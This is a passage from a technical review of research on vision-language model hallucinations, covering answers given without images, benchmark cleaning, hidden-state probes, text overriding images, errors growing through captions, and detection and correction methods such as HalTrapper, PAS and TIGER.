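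Miah and colleagues also tried to catch mirages before they reached the user. They used CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, to check whether the image fits the question. This cut wrongly answered inputs to 7.5 percent of all inputs, or 10 percent of the invalid ones. The check correctly sorted 83.5 percent of inputs into related, unrelated and blank. The check does not make the model itself rely more on images.

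### Benchmark scores without images

If a model can invent an image and still answer correctly, its benchmark scores may say little about its use of images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, first normally and then without the images. They left the prompts unchanged, so a model still received an instruction to answer "based on the microscopy image". They then calculated a mirage score:

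mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The mirage score does not subtract what a model would get right by chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans in the version they used, and random answers would get about half of these right. If c is the accuracy of random guessing, a corrected score is

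(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8 percent) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. With images, it answered 61.5 percent correctly, so its mirage score is 43.8/61.5, or 71 percent. The questions have five options, so c is 20 percent and the corrected score is 23.8/41.5, or 57 percent. A model that got 70 percent of a set of yes/no questions right with images, and 50 percent without them by guessing at random, would also have a mirage score of 71 percent, but its corrected score would be zero.

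The correction leaves a substantial effect for GPT-5.1 and a smaller one for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 335 of the same questions correctly without images. Gemini 3 Pro's mirage score is 47 percent, and its corrected score is 25 percent.

Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. This is weak evidence on yes/no questions, because random guessing scores 50 percent and leaves at most 50 points to gain. Their counts also seem to contradict the claim in two cases. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1 percent on MicroVQA without images, and adding them raised its accuracy by 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, the figures were 37.9 percent and 39.9 points. These counts come from a separate part of the study, so the runs may have differed.

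### Guessing, and learning from the questions alone

Researchers often look for questions that do not need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with mirage mode, in which the image is also missing but the model is not told. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when asked to guess than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 university subjects, its accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher with guessing for five, and tied for two.

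Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had the image, and answers more cautiously when it treats the image as missing. This is possible, but the added instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its answer and conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which still mentioned an image. They tested only one model and did not examine its internal workings. The evidence is clearer that a test that asks models to guess can underestimate how many questions they can answer without images.

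Some benchmarks contain enough hidden patterns in their text for a model to learn to answer the questions without the images. ReXVQA has about 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions and answers with the images removed. On a held-out test set, the model outperformed all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received.

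The original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test answers. But the comparison with radiologists is uneven, because they normally learn to read X-rays, while the model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test. The wording and answer options of those questions could reveal which answer was likely. The result therefore shows a serious weakness in the benchmark, but not that the leading models use the same patterns, since they had not had this training and scored lower.

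### Cleaning a benchmark with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that they cannot answer from text:

1. Run every model on the whole benchmark without images, and without telling it that they are missing.
2. Remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training data and the removed questions, then remove any further questions that this model answers correctly.
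4. Test all the models with images on the questions that are left.

They applied it to three models and skipped the optional step. About three quarters of the questions disappeared, and most scores fell.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
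| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

B-Clean removes questions that models answer correctly by luck as well as those they answer through a shortcut. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions that contained no clues, the chance that all three would miss a given question is 0.8³, or 51 percent, so B-Clean would remove about half of the questions. Testing more models would remove even more. B-Clean actually kept only 23 percent of MicroVQA, so the models were doing more than guessing at random, but luck may still explain many of the removals.

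If the text of a question reveals its answer, several models should tend to get it right without the image. This tendency was weak on MicroVQA, where the three models answered 456, 468 and 335 questions correctly without images. If those successes had been independent of one another, all three models would have missed about 219 questions, and they actually missed 240. On MMMU-Pro, the expected number under independence was about 251 and the actual number was 428, so the models succeeded on the same questions more often there.

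Selection also makes GPT-5.1's score on the cleaned MicroVQA hard to interpret. It answered 37 of 240 questions correctly (15.4 percent), while random guessing would average 48. The cleaned set contains only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If it could not make sense of an image and repeated its earlier answer, it was certain to be wrong, whereas a fresh guess would be right one time in five. A score below 20 percent is therefore unsurprising, even for a model that uses some of the images. Random guessing would also score this low about one time in 20. B-Clean also tends to remove easy questions, which lowers the scores further.

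Asadi and colleagues note that B-Clean scores only allow comparisons between the models that took part in the cleaning. They also point out that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. But both changes are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five questions on MMMU-Pro, and GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten on MedXpertQA-MM. Repeating the runs without images, shuffling the answer options each time, would help separate questions that reveal their answers from questions that a model got right once by luck.

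### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training objective. A VLM learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They compare the best possible model, θ\*, with the best model that ignores images, θ_text:

L(θ_text) − L(θ\*) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

L is the average loss. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains given the image V as well. The difference, I, is the information that the image adds. If the questions nearly determine the answers, I is small and ignoring the images raises L only slightly.

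The answer to 98 percent of the old clock questions was "yes," so the uncertainty before looking at the image was only about 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question with two equally likely answers. Even perfect vision could reduce the average loss on these questions by no more than 0.14 bits. Ahmed and colleagues did not directly measure how much images reduce uncertainty, but for 46.1 percent of their questions, at least one of five models they accessed through APIs answered correctly without the image, sometimes by a lucky guess. Images raised accuracy by between about 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on which of the ten areas the questions covered.

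The formula explains why a model might neglect images, but a model that uses them well can still produce mirages when they are missing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to training data that pairs questions with the right images, so training never penalises the model for answering when the image is blank or mismatched. They suppose that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. Since people tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy, a question about a mole might produce a diagnosis of melanoma. This would account for the diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues obtained, but Ahmed and colleagues assumed this mechanism and did not observe it inside the model.

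Their training experiment supports the idea of a gap. They trained models on questions paired with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same area or a wrong one from another area, and taught them to decline unless the image was right. Mirage rates fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. General training in refusing questions did not have this effect. A loss that rewarded the model for distinguishing the right image from wrong ones also left the rate nearly unchanged when used without examples of declining. However, the trained models sometimes declined to answer about a valid image, in 3.5 to 25 percent of cases across four training runs of the same model.

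### Looking for mirages in the hidden states

The experiments so far involve missing or wrong images. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model sometimes ignores an image it has been given, and whether this can be detected from its hidden states.

Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, so the researchers labelled answers indirectly, by running each question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words (a word-similarity score above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1), they labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like". If the model without the image said that it could not answer or was uncertain because the image was missing, they labelled its answer with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out the remaining ambiguous cases.

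A classifier could learn to separate these groups by topic or style, so the researchers also created pairs of similar questions. GPT-4o-mini rephrased each question four times, and if the five versions produced at least one answer of each kind, the researchers paired one of each. Both answers in a pair concerned the same image and nearly the same question. The method produced 164 examples for Ovis2.5-2B and 738 for Qwen3-VL-32B, with only 18 for Ovis on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA.

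They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from hidden states. For comparison, they trained a text classifier on only the words of the response. They also tried a probe on the difference between the hidden states with and without the image. The table gives accuracy in percent for training on the paired questions, where guessing would score 50.

| Model and benchmark | Text classifier | Hidden-state probe | Difference probe |
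|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

The hidden-state probes generally do better than the text classifier, though sometimes only slightly. Ben-Levi and colleagues state that they did better for every model, benchmark and part of the network, but in their own results a probe on the output of Ovis's feed-forward networks reached 63.3 percent on MedXpertQA, below the text classifier's 66.7 percent. They also report accuracies of up to 81 percent for attention heads on the paired questions, but they selected the best head by its test score, which makes the reported accuracy higher than it would be on new data.

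The difference probe's very high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because its labels also come from comparing the responses with and without the image. An answer counts as mirage-like only if the two responses are similar, and similar responses tend to produce similar hidden states. In the other group, one response answers the question and the other says that the image is missing. A probe could separate the two groups by the size of the difference in hidden states without detecting anything about how the model used the image.

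Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model infers the answer from the text and uses no visual information. In the second, a spurious image, the model constructs something like an internal picture and answers from that. Their evidence is indirect. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where GPT-5-mini judged 98 percent of the mirage-like questions unanswerable for a person without the image, compared with 58 percent on MMMU-Pro and 50 percent on MedXpertQA. Relative to the bare prompt "What is the answer?", the actual question raised the log-probability that Ovis gave to the correct answer by an average of 1.20 for MMMU-Pro and 0.30 for MedXpertQA, but lowered it by 0.41 for VQA-RAD. They argue that the text of VQA-RAD questions helps so little that the model must be drawing on an imagined picture.

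There are simpler explanations than an internal picture. Many VQA-RAD questions call for a yes or no, so a model that tends to say "no" would give the same answer with and without the scan. If the questions that GPT-5-mini classified as needing an image produced a different kind of mirage from the rest, training separate probes on the two groups should have improved accuracy, but it stayed between 58 and 61 percent.

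The labels are also only proxies. As with the question about the sink, an answer that stays the same without the photograph does not show whether the model used the photograph when it was available. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational and that the proposed split is a hypothesis. Testing it would require altering the supposed internal picture and checking whether the answer changes.

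### Text that contradicts the image

Text can also override an image that is present and correct. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested this on ten VLMs, using 1,000 questions each about photographs, documents and mathematical figures, and 2,500 about the brand of a web page. For each question outside the web-page set, GPT-4o wrote one description that led to the correct answer and another, similar in structure, that led to a wrong one. The researchers used Wikipedia passages as irrelevant text. In a sentence before the text, they warned the models that it might contain errors.

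As a check on the descriptions, three models answered the questions without the photographs. With the false descriptions, they got only 16 to 19 percent right, so the text did mislead them. With irrelevant Wikipedia passages, one model, Molmo-7B-D, still got 35 percent right, probably because many answers are easy to guess.

To measure which source a model prefers, they looked at cases where the image alone and the text alone led the model to different answers:

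text preference ratio = p_txt / (p_txt + p_img)

When the model was given both the text and the image, p_txt is the share of cases in which it kept its answer from the text alone, and p_img is the share in which it kept its answer from the image alone. This table shows the effect of false text on five of the ten models.

| Model | Photographs: accuracy (%), before → after | Text preference (%) | Documents: accuracy (%), before → after | Text preference (%) |
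|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 → 28.7 | 85.5 | 53.6 → 10.0 | 87.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 → 42.9 | 67.6 | 64.0 → 15.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 → 50.8 | 29.2 | 90.5 → 57.5 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 70.8 | 27.1 | 85.0 → 73.6 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 → 68.2 | 9.6 | 87.0 → 84.6 | 3.2 |

The models could answer most of these questions from the image, so poor vision alone does not explain the lower scores. Larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT followed the false text less often, but even the largest followed it in most conflicts. Smaller commercial models were also susceptible. Claude Haiku, for example, preferred the text in 83 percent of conflicts when the text was false and 87 percent when it was true, which suggests that the model made little use of the photograph to check the text.

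The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the image nor the text. Qwen2-VL-7B preferred the text in only 29 percent of conflicts, but its accuracy on photographs fell by 35 points. False text can apparently lead a model to a wrong answer other than the one in the text. Because Deng and colleagues required an exact match, some of the omitted answers may have been the model's original answers in different words.

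Telling the model which input to trust had little effect on its preference for text. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the preference was 16.8 percent when the model was told to focus on the text and 14.2 percent when it was told to focus on the image. Placing the text before the image strengthened the preference. Deng and colleagues reduced it by training models on examples with true, false and irrelevant text.

A model may be right to follow a supplied document over the image, as when an estate agent's inventory lists a kettle and the photograph is dark. The false descriptions were also unusually persuasive, because GPT-4o wrote them to answer the question. The web pages are closer to a real situation. A phishing site can insert another brand's name into its code while the screenshot still shows the brand it imitates. Such code reduced Molmo-7B-D's accuracy at naming the brand from 87.4 to 41.4 percent and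 LLaVA-NeXT-7B's from 78.6 to 55.3 percent. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell by three points, and GPT-4o's did not fall. All ten models date from around 2024, so current models may perform differently.

An image can also contradict the model's prior when the prompt contains no false text. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) studied such conflicts in eleven open models. Whether a model followed the image depended on the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior, and blurring the image made models more likely to follow every kind of prior. This agrees with the finger-skateboarding example. Degrading only the object that contradicted the prior could change the answer, but degrading an equally large area elsewhere did not. Restoring only that object in a blurred image made the models rely more on the image again.

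## How the model's earlier words mislead its later ones

A VLM's own output, like a user's text, can become a misleading text pathway, and it grows with every sentence the model writes. If a model describing the kitchen photograph wrongly writes that a kettle stands on the counter, it may go on to mention steam or a cup of tea. A true description can also cause errors, because once the text describes a kitchen, the language prior makes a kettle a likely next detail even if the photograph doesn't show one.

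*Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) was the first study of how a VLM's hallucinations affect its later output, an effect called snowballing. Rohrbach and colleagues had earlier linked hallucinated objects to familiar words such as "kitchen", but they did not test what happens without those words.

*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. It used images that contain one object or setting but lack another that often accompanies it, and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for either a free description or a list of short, separate facts. For an image of a wakeboarder, the model's description attached the tow rope to a boat that was not visible, while its list connected the rope to an unseen source. Listing facts reduced mentions of the absent objects by a factor of about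 2.6. This fits the idea that writing continuous prose leads the model to mention things that usually accompany what it has already described. However, the two prompts also differ in wording, and a list still leaves earlier items in the context.

### Errors by position in the text

In *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, Han, Cho and Hong (2026) measured how errors grow within a description. They split 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions into 4,989 claims, each roughly a sentence, and used CHAIR to find mentioned objects that weren't in the images.

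| Position of the claim | False object mentions (%) | Claims with a false object, among those that mention objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.12 | 6.67 |
| Second | 6.81 | 10.47 |
| Third | 9.74 | 13.60 |
| Fourth or later | 17.92 | 19.90 |

The share of false mentions more than quadruples. (The captions averaged just over three claims, so the last row covers only the longer ones, whose images may have been harder to describe.)

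Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, tested whether the image loses influence at the same time. At each step of a caption, they compared the model's predictions for the next word with and without the image:

JSD( p(y_t | v, x, y_<t) ‖ p(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here v is the image, x is the instruction and y_<t is the caption so far. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In a sample of 100, object words in the first fifth of the caption had a high divergence and a low hallucination rate. For those in the rest of the caption, the divergence was much lower and the hallucination rate was about ten times as high. VCD and DeCo, two methods that correct predictions during generation, kept the divergence somewhat higher but did not stop the decline.

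Liu and colleagues conclude that the model relies more and more on language priors. But the distributions with and without the image should converge somewhat even in a model that uses the image well. The model wrote the caption with the image available, so by the third sentence the run without the image has two sentences of description to work from. Once a caption has mentioned an oven and a sink, a refrigerator is easy to predict, and the image may well show one. A low divergence means that the image adds little to what the text already suggests, which is a risk factor for hallucination but doesn't prove that the next object named is missing from the image.

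Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, divided LLaVA-1.5's captions of 500 COCO images into phrases and found that hallucinations peak at the start of each phrase. Errors therefore do not just build up steadily from word to word. The researchers suggest that the model is most vulnerable when it has to introduce something new and match it to the image. Another possible explanation is that phrases tend to name their objects early.

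### Length or context

These measurements do not show whether the text's length or its content causes the errors. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tried to separate the two, using LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 COCO images. They scored each object's position as its place in the response divided by the response's length. In one test they cropped the image to a central square with about a third of the original area. In the other they added two sentences of description to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes moved hallucinations earlier in the response, and adding more sentences of description moved them earlier still.

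Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a pressure for completeness. A model that has run out of objects it recognises goes on to name others that would suit the scene. A cropped image offers fewer objects and an enriched prompt uses up some of them, so the model starts inventing objects sooner. If only the length of the response mattered, the errors should have stayed at the same point in the response.

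The enriched prompts lengthen the text, so that test alone cannot rule out length as the explanation. Cropping adds no text, but it can cut through objects and make them harder to recognise. Together, the tests are reasonable evidence that context matters. A more direct test would insert a false object into the model's own half-written caption, or delete a true one, and compare what the model writes next.

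The researchers also propose that the model's need to keep to the subject, for coherence, conflicts with its need to avoid repetition, and that its attention spreads out when it finds nothing new in the image. As evidence, they compared the image attention maps for objects in the same caption. Maps for real objects focused on different places and had little in common, while maps for hallucinated objects were diffuse and similar to one another.

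*Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) also finds that attention is scattered for hallucinated words, and uses this to detect them. But *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) finds that attention for a hallucinated "bowl" converged on specific regions in layers 20 to 27, just as it did for a real "chair", and that hallucinated objects received about as much image attention as real ones. The results may differ because the studies average over different layers and heads.

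Hallucinated objects also tend to recur. Zheng and colleagues gave the models five different prompts for each image. On average, about 30 percent of hallucinations were objects that appeared in only one of the five responses, and the other 70 percent were objects that appeared in at least two. These percentages count an object once for every response in which it appears, so the share of distinct objects that recur is smaller, between 32 and 54 percent if the 30 percent figure is exact.

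If a model mentions the same kettle after five different openings, and the kettle isn't in the image, the picture of a kitchen may be causing the error directly, rather than the model's earlier words. But any five descriptions of a kitchen have many words in common, so the earlier text could still be causing it each time.

### HalTrapper

Zheng and colleagues built a method on these findings. HalTrapper deliberately provokes hallucinations in order to learn which objects to suppress:

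1. **Induce.** The model writes a caption. Where the caption would end, HalTrapper adds "There is also", so the model has to name another object, which is often an invented one. In separate prompts, the model lists what it recognises in the image and imagines what might lie beyond the frame in several directions.
2. **Detect.** An object in the caption becomes a suspect if its attention map closely resembles that of the object named after "There is also". HalTrapper also suspects objects that the model imagines in many directions but seldom recognises in the image.
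3. **Suppress.** The model writes the caption again while a second run receives the suspects' names as extra text beside the image. This makes the suspects more likely in the second run, and HalTrapper subtracts that run's scores.

The adjusted logit of each token is

(1 + α) ℓ − α ℓ_suspects

where ℓ is the normal logit, ℓ_suspects is the logit from the second run, and α is 1 in the experiments. Suppose that "kettle" and "sink" both have a logit of 3, and that listing "kettle" as a suspect raises its logit to 5 without affecting "sink". The adjusted logits are then 1 for "kettle" and 3 for "sink". (These numbers are invented.)

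The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false object gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50 percent. On LLaVA-1.5, the attention comparison reached 82.3 percent and the imagination prompts 77.5 percent. Using only an object's position in the response gave 70.7 percent. The imagination prompts reached only 60.5 percent on MiniGPT-4, perhaps because that model follows instructions less well.

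With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, HalTrapper lowered LLaVA-1.5's C_S from 52.2 to 41.6 percent and its C_I from 14.6 to 11.9 percent. The captions stayed about 100 words long and still mentioned 80 percent of the objects present, so the improvement did not come from shorter or less complete captions. But four in ten captions still contained a false object. MiniGPT-4's C_S fell by 11 points with greedy decoding but by only about one point with beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once. On AMBER, another captioning benchmark, HalTrapper lowered the share of responses containing hallucinations from 50.3 to 46.1 percent for the newer Qwen2-VL.

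### The Prelim Attention Score

A simpler detector looks only at how much attention an object word pays to the words before it. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, call the part of the answer that the model has already generated the "prelim". The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) of an object word at position k is

PAS = (1/H) Σ_h Σ_j A_h(k, j)

Here j runs over the earlier tokens of the answer, A_h(k, j) is the weight that attention head h gives to token j, and H is the number of heads in the layer. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score is supposed to indicate a hallucination.

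PAS is based on the idea that an object word is suspect if the image adds little information about it. Ahmed and colleagues used this measure for whole answers, but here it is applied to the next word, given the instruction and the answer so far. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues first tried to estimate it directly. To predict the next word without the actual image, they averaged the model's predictions over a set of other images, one for each type of object in the dataset. For COCO this takes 80 extra runs. Three versions of the estimate gave average AUROCs of 74.5, 80.2 and 82.2 percent.

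PAS needs no extra runs and averaged 85.0 percent over three models and two datasets. The best competing detector, which uses attention to the image, averaged 80.3 percent, although it beat PAS on MiniGPT-4's COCO captions by 88.0 to 85.6.

It is less clear that PAS detects what it is supposed to detect, which is the model ignoring the image and continuing from its own words. The score works best in the first layer, where hidden states do not yet contain information from other tokens. Attention to the instructions detects hallucinations almost equally well there (84.7 percent on COCO, compared with 84.8 for PAS). PAS also rises as the answer gets longer, because there are more earlier words to attend to. If 600 image and instruction tokens come before the answer and attention is spread evenly, the score is about 1.5 percent for the tenth token and 14 percent for the hundredth. Since hallucinations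 also become more common later in the answer, a detector could do well just by tracking position.

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that position alone detects hallucinations about as accurately as established detectors that use the model's internal signals, and that it ranked first or second for some models. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues did not include position among the baselines in their main comparison.

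Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, show how position can distort attention statistics. Averaged over whole captions, LLaVA-1.5's real objects receive more image attention than its false ones. At most individual positions, however, false objects receive as much or more. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when someone combines the groups. For example, suppose that image attention is 0.30 for real objects and 0.32 for false ones early in a caption, and 0.10 and 0.12 late in it. If 80 percent of real objects and 20 percent of false ones appear early, the overall averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for false ones. (Again, the figures are invented.)

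In the HaloProbe experiments, a detector reached an AUROC of 81.7 percent using only an object's position, how often the caption repeats it, and whether this was its first mention. Adding the model's confidence and the attention of every head in every layer raised this to 93.5 percent, so detailed attention patterns contain useful information. But when Zohrabi and colleagues tested the detector on false objects from early positions and real ones from late positions, its accuracy was only 62.3 percent, while an ordinary classifier's was 52.7 percent, barely better than guessing.

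They also had GPT-5 delete the flagged objects from finished captions. This reduced LLaVA-1.5's C_S from 51.6 to 17.6 percent, but only to 37.4 percent when the detector had no information about position or repetition.

PAS has not been shown to work beyond naming objects in open-ended descriptions. Clark (2026) writes in *Seeing Or Guessing?*, a news release from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where several of the inventors of PAS work, that it could eventually support checks on medical images and engineering diagrams, but the published experiments covered neither use.

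### Admitting one claim at a time

Detecting faulty text helps only if the system then acts on it. Some methods change how the network computes each word. CRoPS and NoLan subtract the scores of a second run, and Context Embedding Injection alters hidden states. Another approach leaves generation unchanged and controls which words stay in the context or reach the reader.

Han and colleagues let the model write a full caption, split it into sentences and keep the first one without checking it. For each later sentence c, they calculate how much the image supports it:

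E(c) = (1/n) [log p(c | image, earlier sentences) − log p(c | blank input, earlier sentences)]

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and both runs also receive the instruction. If E(c) falls below a threshold (0.25 for LLaVA-1.5), the method discards that sentence and everything after it, since later sentences may depend on the rejected one. For example, a sentence whose average log-probability is −1.0 with the image and −1.4 without it scores 0.4 and stays. If the next sentence averages −0.9 with the image and −1.0 without it, it scores 0.1, and the caption ends before it.

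The method halved LLaVA-1.5's C_S, from 21.9 to 10.9 percent, and lowered C_I from 7.1 to 5.8 percent. Similarity to human-written captions rose slightly. Some of the gain comes from stopping early, since the first claims alone had a false-mention rate of 4.1 percent, below the method's 5.8 percent. A comparison with captions cut at random to the same length would show how much the evidence score contributes.

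The averaging can also hide errors. A sentence that correctly mentions an oven, a sink and a bowl may pass even if it also mentions a kettle that isn't there, because the image strongly supports its other words. When the check rejects a sentence, it also discards any accurate sentences that follow. Decoding with the check runs at about a third of the speed of ordinary greedy decoding.

For yes/no questions, the method instead adjusts the model's preference for "yes" according to how much the image supports the question's content. LLaVA-1.5's average F1 on POPE rose from 84.1 to 86.5. But its accuracy fell from 83.5 to 81.0 percent in the adversarial setting, where familiar combinations of objects are most misleading.

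Zhang and colleagues intervene earlier, before a false phrase can influence the next one. They trained a small network on the VLM's own judgments to score how well a phrase matches the image. When a phrase scores too low, the method tries other first words for it and, if necessary, applies a contrastive penalty. On AMBER, the method halved LLaVA-1.5's rate of false object mentions, from 7.8 to 3.9 percent, but the share of the image's objects it mentioned fell from 51.0 to 48.2 percent. Hallucinations accumulated from phrase to phrase at about a seventh of the original rate, which supports the idea that removing early errors prevents some later ones.

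### Checking each object in a fresh context

Liu and colleagues check an object without the earlier words in the caption. They give the model the image again with the instruction "Describe any element of the image with only one word or phrase" and measure the probability that it answers, say, "kettle". This probability separated real from false objects with an AUROC of 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for the word's probability in the original caption, so the same model can judge its objects better without its caption.

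One way to use this check is to sample ten captions and choose the one whose objects have the highest average probability. The other is to sample three captions, discard every sentence that mentions an object with a probability of 1 percent or less, and ask the model to combine the remaining sentences. F1 here combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

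| Model | C_S (%): original | Best of ten | Filter and combine | F1: original | Best of ten | Filter and combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 | 28.8 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 60.8 | 34.2 | 13.2 | 71.6 | 74.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 | 16.6 | 8.4 | 74.4 | 72.7 | 70.6 |

The reductions are large, and LLaVA-1.5's captions did not become much shorter, but they left out more real objects. Choosing among ten captions instead of taking one lowered the share of real objects mentioned from 77.1 to 70.4 percent, and filtering lowered it from 77.8 to 66.7 percent. This is probably because the question asks for only one element of the image. Few people would pick a spoon as the one element to name in a kitchen, so a real spoon may get a very low probability.

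The main results also depend on a list of about 500 nouns for the 80 COCO object types that CHAIR counts, so the method checks exactly the objects it is scored on. When the VLM had to pick out the objects itself, errors still fell, but by less. The check also removes only the caption, although Liu and colleagues call it "language-prior-free". The prior in the weights remains, so a picture of a kitchen could still raise the probability of "kettle".

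### TIGER, and why rereading can repeat an error

A model can also try to correct a finished answer. In the usual procedure, it processes the image again together with its answer, writes feedback, and revises the answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that false claims in the answer can influence how the model interprets the image, so the feedback may confirm those claims.

Their alternative, TIGER, keeps the two apart. The model first lists what it observes in the image as short facts, each with two entities and a relation, such as "bowl, on, counter". It then extracts facts in the same form from its answer without access to the image. A separate program compares the lists and gives each claim f a risk score:

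r(f) = 1 − s(f) + λ c(f)

The support s(f) is high when a similar fact appears among the observations, or when closely related claims about the same entity have support. The conflict c(f) is high when an observation about the same subject differs from the claim, for example two trucks instead of three. The weight λ determines how much conflicts count. TIGER selects the riskiest claims, has the model revise those parts of the answer with the image available, and repeats this, usually for five rounds.

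Zhao and colleagues tested the components on COCO with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. BERTScore measures how similar a caption is to human-written ones.

| Version | C_S (%) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.0 | 0.588 |
| Feedback from rereading the image and answer together | 8.0 | 0.528 |
| Separate lists of facts, feedback as ordinary text | 7.0 | 0.603 |
| Full TIGER | 5.0 | 0.643 |

Feedback from rereading made the captions worse. The drop in BERTScore is much clearer than the increase in C_S from 7 to 8 percent, which is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Existing methods that reread the answer also had mixed results. Volcano, for instance, left Qwen's C_S unchanged but lowered LLaVA-1.5's from 6 to 4 percent. Rereading evidently repeats errors only some of the time.

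To examine the mechanism, the researchers took 1,000 images that lacked an object common in such scenes and checked how often the feedback mentioned that object. It did so 5 percent of the time with rereading and 2 percent with TIGER. The evidence is ambiguous because an instruction to delete a nonexistent object, such as a boat, also counts as a mention.

They also prove a limit on the expected total risk after T rounds, given some assumptions about how well repairs work:

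E[R_T] ≤ (1 − αε)ᵀ R_0 + (β + ξ) / (αε)

R_0 is the initial risk, α is the share of claims selected in each round, and ε is the progress made on each selected claim. New errors from the repairs (β) and mistakes in extracting facts (ξ) set a floor that more rounds cannot lower. If α is 0.3 and ε is 0.5, the first term shrinks to 44 percent of the initial risk after five rounds. But R is TIGER's own score, so the limit does not guarantee that the answer becomes more accurate. If the model mistakenly lists a kettle among its observations, an answer that mentions the kettle will appear well supported.

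TIGER tolerated some errors of this kind. When the researchers deleted or added 30 percent of the facts in the observation list, the results worsened but were still better than without correction. The full procedure takes 12 calls to the model and 199 seconds per image, compared with 38.5 seconds for the original caption. Three rounds take 133 seconds and bring C_S to 5.5 percent. LLaVA-1.5's initial C_S was only 6 percent in this study, compared with about 50 percent in the studies of long captions. The COCO results are therefore weak evidence of how TIGER would perform on long descriptions, where earlier words have the most opportunity to mislead later ones.

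## Tracing the routes from text and image to the answer

Removing an image or deleting a sentence shows whether the answer depends on that input, but not how the information travels through the network. To find the route, researchers have to examine the network's internal computations. Knock-out blocks a route, causal tracing restores part of a damaged run, and relevance propagation divides the credit for an answer among the input tokens. Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes detected patterns in hidden states but did not trace a route.

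### Blocking attention

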